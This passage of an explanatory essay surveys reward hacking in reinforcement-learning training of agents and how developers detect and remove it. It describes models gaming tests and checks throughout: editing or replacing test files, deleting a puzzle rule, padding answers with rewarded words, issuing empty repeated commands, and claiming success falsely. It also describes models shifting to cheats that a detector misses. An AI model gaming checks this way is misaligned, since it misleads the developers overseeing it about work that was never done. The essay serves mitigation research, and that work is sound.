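The clearest case of a model learning and then losing a habit comes from a variant of Countdown-Code. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. They multiplied the flawed test's result by a second model's estimate of how likely an answer was to be a demonstration rather than the trained model's own output. They kept training this second model, the discriminator, alongside the first.

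Cheating rose at around step 30, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator classified it as typical of the trained model and gave it a lower reward. By the end, the model cheated about 1% of the time and solved about 60% of the puzzles, up from 20%. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point ended with the model cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty compares outputs word by word, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the same text.

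In all three studies, the models still behaved well fairly often when the correction took effect. Beigi and colleagues' over-cautious model answered more than three quarters of harmless requests. Damani and colleagues' discriminator reacted soon after cheating began to rise, and Baldo and colleagues added penalties throughout training. None of the studies tested a model that behaved well only 2% of the time, the case in which the calculation predicts the slowest recovery.

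A web agent could reach that point before its developer notices. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. With a lenient judge, every step of such a period could make thorough runs rarer.

### Starting again with a repaired reward

A developer can avoid the unlearning problem by discarding the agent and training a new one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested this in simulators with small control programs instead of language models. One program steered autonomous vehicles on a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. It learned to block the on-ramp so that slower vehicles could not merge. Another gave insulin to a simulated patient, and its reward emphasized low treatment costs at the expense of health.

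They repaired each reward by comparing runs of the misbehaving program with runs of a reference program. Simulated human preferences between these runs showed where the reward was too generous, and the method learned a correction to add to it. They then trained new programs from scratch on the repaired rewards. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic-policy simulators, these programs performed nearly as well as possible on the true objective.

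With longer training, the pandemic program improved further, but the insulin program got worse when training ran well past the number of steps used in the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new program for about as long as the repair process took. A judge that has been accurate on an agent's runs so far may not stay accurate on the runs that further training produces.

We can learn little from the experiment about whether an agent that has already learned a habit would recover, because the new programs had never trained on the flawed reward. They also started from scratch, unlike a web agent. A developer would normally go back to the agent's version from before reinforcement learning. If that version learned to browse from runs that the lenient judge had selected, as Kar and colleagues' judge selected theirs, it may already have been trained on a few bad examples like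 those that were enough to bring cheating back in Countdown-Code.

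## What removes a habit, and what takes its place?

A developer can try to remove a shortcut habit by changing which runs the judge passes, which runs the agent imitates, which steps earn reward, or which part of the model learns from a bad run. Every option has a drawback, such as requiring human labels or losing some successes, and several prevent one shortcut but leave another available. No published study appears to have compared these options on a web agent, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and search.

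### Auditing before training

Before the agent has collected any undeserved reward, an exposure audit estimates how fast each habit would collect it. The developer has the starting agent attempt some training tasks, asks people to label which runs failed and why, and then applies the judge to the same runs.

The next table shows an invented audit of 400 runs. The agent completed 120 tasks and failed 280. Of the failures, 160 came from one of the four habits. The judge passed 188 runs, or 47%.

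| Habit | Failures it caused | Failures the judge passed | False-positive rate | Exposure per 1,000 runs | Passes above average per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the first plausible item | 60 | 36 | 60% | 90 | +20 |
| Stopping early | 64 | 24 | 38% | 60 | −15 |
| Answering from snippets | 20 | 14 | 70% | 35 | +12 |
| Skipping the final check | 16 | 12 | 75% | 30 | +11 |

Taking the first plausible item has the highest exposure, even though the judge is more lenient toward snippet answers and skipped checks.

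The last column compares each habit with the average run, the comparison that matters under GRPO. First-item failures make up 15% of runs, and the judge passes them 13 percentage points more often than the average run, or about 20 extra passes per thousand runs. Early stopping has the second-highest exposure, but the judge passes it less often than average, so it would probably not spread on these tasks. It could spread on harder tasks, where the judge might pass only 25% of all runs, so developers should audit easy and hard tasks separately. The audit also doesn't count runs that take a shortcut and deserve to pass.

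*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested a similar score, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The researchers paired patterns that a model exploited with patterns it did not, and measured how often each score ranked the exploited one higher. The adjusted score did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for plain exposure, 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for propensity. Ranking by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, with less accurate judges counted as riskier, was right only 37.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

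Four hundred runs give only a rough ranking of the habits. The counts of 14 and 12 in the table are too close to order the last two. A habit that never appears in 400 runs could still occur in up to about 0.75% of runs (3/400, at 95% confidence). In the main mathematics runs, 0.75% was also the lowest exposure at which any pattern took over (1.92 rewards in 256 responses). If web agents had the same threshold, which nobody has tested, an audit would need about 400 runs to rule out a habit common enough to take over. The mathematics study sampled 4,000 answers for each starting model and set of problems, about 5% of what one training run produces.

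Human labeling is the main expense, since 400 judge calls would cost about five dollars at OpenWebRL's prices. For rare habits, a developer can reduce the labeling by staging failures. Cutting off 100 successful hotel runs just before the save and adding a final answer that claims success produces 100 unfinished runs that the judge should fail. The judge's pass rate on these runs gives a much more precise estimate than 12 passes out of 16, which is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 93%.

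### What a stricter judge costs

If the audit shows that the judge is too lenient, the obvious remedy is a stricter judge. Bai and colleagues measured the trade-off by testing three models as WebGym's judge (GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-27B), with and without a list of criteria for each task. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 80 runs, ten at each of the six lowest difficulty levels and about five at each of the four highest.

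The criteria raised precision and accuracy for all three models. The share of real successes that the judge passed fell slightly with Qwen3-VL-8B and more with GPT-4o, which also gained the most precision. Bai and colleagues attribute this drop to some criteria being too strict. A language model writes the criteria from the task description, so they can require details that the user never asked for. With 80 runs, a handful of verdicts can move any of these figures by several points, but precision rose with every model.

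Whether the lost successes matter depends on how often the agent succeeds. The next table uses the in-house error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured for the lenient WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o and the strict Universal Verifier, with errors treated as random.

| Agent's true success rate | Groups of eight with a rewarded real success, lenient | Same, strict | Share of passed runs that are real successes, lenient | Same, strict |
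|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 84% | 42% | 97% |
| 10% | 47% | 43% | 16% | 88% |
| 2% | 12% | 10% | 3% | 58% |

The strict judge slows learning little more than the lenient one at any of these success rates. At a 2% success rate, the agent learns very little because nine groups in ten contain no rewarded success, but the lenient judge barely helps. It would pass at least one run in 99% of those groups, but 97% of the passed runs would be failures, so the agent would be learning almost entirely from failed runs while its reward curve looked healthy.

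The strict judge harms training when its wrong rejections are concentrated on certain tasks. If a criterion asks for a confirmation page that one booking site never shows, the judge rejects every success on that site, and the agent learns nothing there or learns to avoid what worked. With an average false-negative rate of 32%, the rate could still be 100% on a few tasks. Developers can look for tasks where the judge rejects every run and have people read a few of those runs.

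When an agent rarely earns a reward, giving it easier tasks is better than making the judge more lenient. WebGym creates easier tasks by splitting up the criteria of harder ones. One task asks for an upcoming concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner, with details about the pianist and the event, nine facts in all. The agent earns nothing unless it satisfies every criterion, so Bai and colleagues generate five smaller tasks from this one, with three to seven facts each. The success rate peaked at 38.2% when they sampled tasks uniformly, which yields mostly easy ones, and at 34.5% when they favored hard tasks. They attribute the gap to the greater variety of the easy tasks, so it is only weak evidence that more frequent rewards help.

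A judge can also leave a run undecided. *VeriCUA* describes a verifier that inspects the available evidence itself and treats the agent's report of success as a claim to check. Compared with an ordinary vision-language judge, it cut the false-positive rate from 15.4% to 7.7% on phone tasks and from 27.9% to 13.9% on desktop tasks. But it left 18% of the phone runs and 22% of the desktop runs undecided, and these figures count those runs as failures. In training, a developer could drop undecided runs instead of scoring them zero. However, the verifier relied on reading files and databases on the machine, which isn't possible with a live hotel site.

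### Filtering the runs the agent imitates

When an agent learns by imitation, the filter that selects its training runs serves as the judge. In *Fara-1.5*, a solver built on GPT-5.4 attempts the tasks, and a run enters the training data only if it passes three separate checks.

On live websites, a run passes the correctness check only if the Universal Verifier rates its process at 0.8 or higher. On the developers' six synthetic sites, which include an email service and a calendar, the pipeline compares the site's database before and after the run, and a model decides whether the changes are exactly what the task called for. If a hotel list were stored in such a database, a hotel that the agent falsely claimed to have saved would be missing from it. The developers report fewer labeling errors with this check than with the Universal Verifier, and they use synthetic sites whenever a task allows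 it.

The efficiency check rates each run from 1 to 5 based on loops and unnecessary actions, and keeps those rated 4 or 5. The last check covers steps where the agent should consult the user. It sorts tasks by whether the user authorized the irreversible action, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details, and rejects runs where the agent went ahead without approval.

Each check catches something the others miss. A correct run can include unnecessary steps, an efficient run can end in an invented result, and either can include a made-up phone number. But the efficiency check could discourage thoroughness, because the developers count repeated checks of a page's state as wasteful. A filter that treats opening the saved list as unnecessary would remove the runs that teach the agent to make a final check. A developer could prevent this by exempting the first look at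 a result after each action that changes the site.

The pipeline's nine-billion-parameter agent scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, against 34.1% for the older Fara-7B. The solver, the tasks and the base model also changed, and nobody tested the filters separately, so their share of the gain is unknown.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that models can learn to cheat in ways the check misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a very small language model in six toy environments. In one, the model answered questions such as the color of a banana and earned undeserved extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". Their detector recognized the first three words but not the fourth. When they penalized the runs it flagged, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments,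 discarding flagged runs had much the same effect as penalizing them, and the models ended up cheating almost only in ways the detector missed.

### Starting from cleaner data

A developer can also go back to a version of the agent from before the habit, ideally one that never imitated wrongly passed runs. The mathematics experiments offer some support for this. For the judge that was easiest to fool, the researchers fine-tuned three starting models on examples with the planted patterns and three on the same examples without them. All three planted models later exploited the judge, and none of the clean ones did within 300 steps. Both groups faced the same flawed judge, so the difference came from their starting habits. A web agent's habits would be harder to remove this way, because the base model may already stop early and trust snippets.

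Restarting with a repaired judge doesn't guarantee a clean result either. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find flaws in a reward model, retrained the reward model on those flaws, and then ran reinforcement learning again from the original starting point. On programming tasks, Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 56.9% of its answers under the flawed reward and 32.3% under the retrained one, compared with 3.8% before any reinforcement learning. A second approach lowered gaming to 18.4% and raised the share of problems solved from 36.8% to 38.4%. It used a separate classifier to estimate whether each answer was genuine, and scaled down the reward for suspected exploits during training.

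Another option is to keep the current agent and add thorough demonstrations. No experiment seems to have tried this on a web agent with an established shortcut habit, but the planted patterns show how much a small share of examples can affect behavior. When about 2% of the fine-tuning examples contained a pattern, the model produced it in 1.9% to 2.6% of its answers. At 1%, it did so in 0.4% to 0.7%. Those patterns were short strings, while a thorough booking takes a dozen coordinated steps, so the same share of thorough runs would probably have less effect.

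Even a modest increase in the share of thorough runs would speed recovery, because recovery is slowest when thorough runs are rarest. In the earlier two-strategy calculation, the agent had to get from 2% thorough runs back to 80%. If demonstrations first raised the share to 10%, recovery would take about 70% less time. Under the replicator equation, which predicts a faster start, it would take about a third less time.

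### Paying for the missing step

Skipping a check barely changes an outcome reward, so a developer might reward the check directly, for example with a bonus for opening the hotel's page. But the agent may then learn to open the page without using the information on it.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes in detail a case where this went wrong. The reward for a question-answering search agent added up the overlap between its answer and the reference answer, points for matching the retrieved text, and deductions for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed calls. Each part counted whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000, the training score had climbed to about 0.50 and about 88% of the agent's answers appeared grounded in the retrieved text, but its accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma first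 suspected that the agent was running out of space for its answers, but the collapse recurred after the limit was doubled.

Verma's remedy is to let correctness control the other rewards. If F is the overlap score, between 0 and 1, and B is the sum of the behavior points, the reward becomes

F + F × σ(F) × B

where σ is the logistic function. The factor F × σ(F) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for one that is half right and 0.73 for a fully correct one. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing for looking well researched. The hacking stopped. Without the gate, the agent got worse at the task, and with the overlap score alone it collapsed into pointless tool calls. Verma's tests of the individual behavior rewards are mostly unfinished, and the gate has a cost on hard tasks. If nearly every answer is wrong, it stays shut and the behavior rewards teach nothing.

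The gate also does less to discourage empty steps than it seems to. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent is right 80% of the time when it answers from the snippet and 85.5% of the time when it reads the page first. Suppose also that the judge is perfect. The next table adds a bonus of 0.2 for opening the page.

| What the agent does | No bonus | Bonus always paid | Bonus only if the answer is right |
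|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the snippet | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Opens the page, ignores it, answers from the snippet | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Opens the page and uses it | 0.855 | 1.055 | 1.026 |

Both bonuses give the agent a strong reason to open the page but little added reason to read it, since the advantage of real reading over an empty visit is 0.055 without the gate and 0.066 with it. The gate mainly prevents the agent from giving up correctness for bonus points. A lenient judge would weaken that protection, because it would open the gate for every wrong answer it passes. Proof-of-Use comes closer to rewarding real reading, because it checks whether the agent reacts when someone changes the retrieved text.

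Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, observed such empty steps during training. Their agents fix software and work in a command-line terminal. A language model divides each run into stages, such as finding the cause of a bug or testing a repair. Programs check the goals in each stage that code can test, and a language model judges the rest. Where a stage required repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could run the same test command several times, and the judge might accept it. Other empty actions included printing text to the screen and rereading the same files.

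Their defense has two parts. One limits what a stage can earn. Let α be 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed, and let β be 1 or −1 depending on whether the agent met the stage's goals. The reward for a step is

α + 0.5β if the run succeeded, and α + 0.2β if it failed

so steps in a successful run earn between 0.5 and 1.5 and steps in a failed run between −1.2 and −0.8. However well the agent performs the stages, a failed run can never overtake a successful one. Wang and colleagues use these stage rewards only in groups where every run failed or at least three quarters succeeded, because the outcome alone teaches little there. Stage rewards can thus keep hard tasks useful when no run succeeds.

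The other part is a set of simple rules that detect repeated or empty commands and lower the reward for those steps to −1 or less. The rules can only subtract, so the agent can't earn reward by satisfying them. Wang and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the rules. Without them, repeated commands became 66.8% more common than in the untrained model, and the agent solved 49.4% of the problems in a standard software benchmark. With them, repeated commands almost disappeared and the agent solved 56.0%.

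A web version might deduct reward when the agent opens a page and leaves it without scrolling or using anything on it. But the rules cover only the rituals the developer has thought of, and an agent that scrolls once before leaving would satisfy this one.

### Blocking one shortcut

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the researchers repeated four earlier mathematics runs with a rule that always rejected one loophole pattern. They wrote down their predictions before training. All four models still ended up exploiting something.

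In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, meaning the one the judge accepted most often. The model had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In another run, they blocked the pattern the model had been exploiting, and it exploited the one with the next-highest exposure instead. In all three of these runs, the pattern the model originally exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In none of the four runs was it the one with the highest false-positive rate.

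The fourth run was the exception. With the earlier winner blocked, exposure predicted that answers disguised as system messages would take over. The judge accepted those answers 30% of the time, barely above its overall rate of 26%, so they had almost no advantage and never spread. The model instead adopted false claims of authority, which ranked third by exposure. In the two runs where the researchers blocked an earlier winner, blocking it delayed the first takeover by only 10 and 20 steps out of 300.

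Blocking one shortcut can strengthen the others. Suppose the developer in the invented audit makes the judge reject every first-item failure. The judge then passes 152 of the 400 runs instead of 188, so the average pass rate falls from 47% to 38% and each remaining shortcut looks better by comparison. Passes above average rise from 12 to 16 per thousand for snippet answers and from 11 to 15 for skipped checks. Early stopping goes from clearly below average to roughly average. A developer should therefore repeat the audit after every change to the judge.

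The substitute can also be a shortcut that goes undetected. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code puzzles, where the model can cheat by editing the test file. They built a detector that recognized when the model replaced the test with one that always passes. The model could also cheat by removing only the rule that each number may be used once. Before reinforcement learning, it replaced the test in 2.0% of its answers and removed the rule in 1.6%.

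With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped replacing tests and instead removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer with only that detector would have seen no cheating. Similarly, a web judge that requires a screenshot of sorted prices might get one from an agent that sorted correctly but left out the free-cancellation filter.

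### Confining the habit

Ward and colleagues propose using the detector to decide which neurons training updates, leaving the reward unchanged. They add two sets of new neurons, "retain" and "forget", to every layer and train only those. Both sets are active while the model works on the puzzles. If the detector flags an answer, training updates only the forget set, at double strength. Otherwise it updates both. The model also practices separate programming problems that offer no way to cheat, with only the retain set active, so that it learns to work without the forget set. After training, the researchers delete the forget set.

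The detector's verdict never affects the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for evading it. With both sets active, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted one set, cheating of every kind fell to almost nothing, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the cheat-proof puzzles than it had before reinforcement learning, similar to the best alternatives. When the researchers instead updated both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the drop in cheating depended on the routing.

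The undetected kinds of cheating did not increase during training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model had little to gain from exploring them because the detected kind already earned full reward. The method leaves that known loophole open, which may keep the model from turning to the undetected kinds.

They also tried a version without reinforcement learning, training Qwen3-32B to imitate runs on multi-step programming tasks. Half of the runs contained cheating, and the training procedure had labels for only a fifth of those. When tested on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat, the model never did. The untrained model and a model trained on data with every cheating run removed each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the cheating rate was below about 5% with nearly all the methods, so this one had no clear advantage. Each result comes from a single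 training run.

The method often did worse at the real task than an ordinary penalty, probably in part because some useful skills end up in the neurons that the researchers delete. It can also fail if the model cheats in every answer, since no honest answers remain to learn from. The detectors were simple rules with known blind spots, not model judges. The reinforcement learning covered only tasks with a single answer.

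For a web agent, a rule could flag runs that end without opening any page beyond the search results, and send their updates to the removable part. But answering from snippets relies on many of the same skills as answering carefully, such as writing a good query and reading a price, so deleting the habit might delete some of those skills too.

### Habits, questions and substitutes

For each habit, the next table gives a question a judge could ask to catch it and the behavior that might then replace it. These replacements are predictions, and the last column shows what supports them.

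| Habit | Question for the judge | Likely substitute | Evidence for the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Which screenshot settles each thing the user asked for? | Performing the remaining steps without completing them, such as clicking save and ignoring a sign-in window | Indirect: the software agents in *Lean4AgenticRL* satisfied a judge with empty commands |
| Answering from snippets | Which page, other than a list of search results, states this fact? | Opening the page and still answering from the snippet | Indirect: a search agent often carried on as if it had read something useful after researchers replaced the retrieved text |
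| Taking the first plausible item | Which screenshot compares this item with every other one that qualifies? | Sorting the list but dropping one of the user's conditions | Indirect and weaker: models in the experiments of Ward and colleagues removed a rule from the test once replacing the test no longer paid |
| Skipping the final check | Which screenshot, taken after the action, shows that it worked? | Opening the cart or list and reporting success whatever it contains | Indirect: repeated commands became 66.8% more common in *Lean4AgenticRL* when nothing penalized them |
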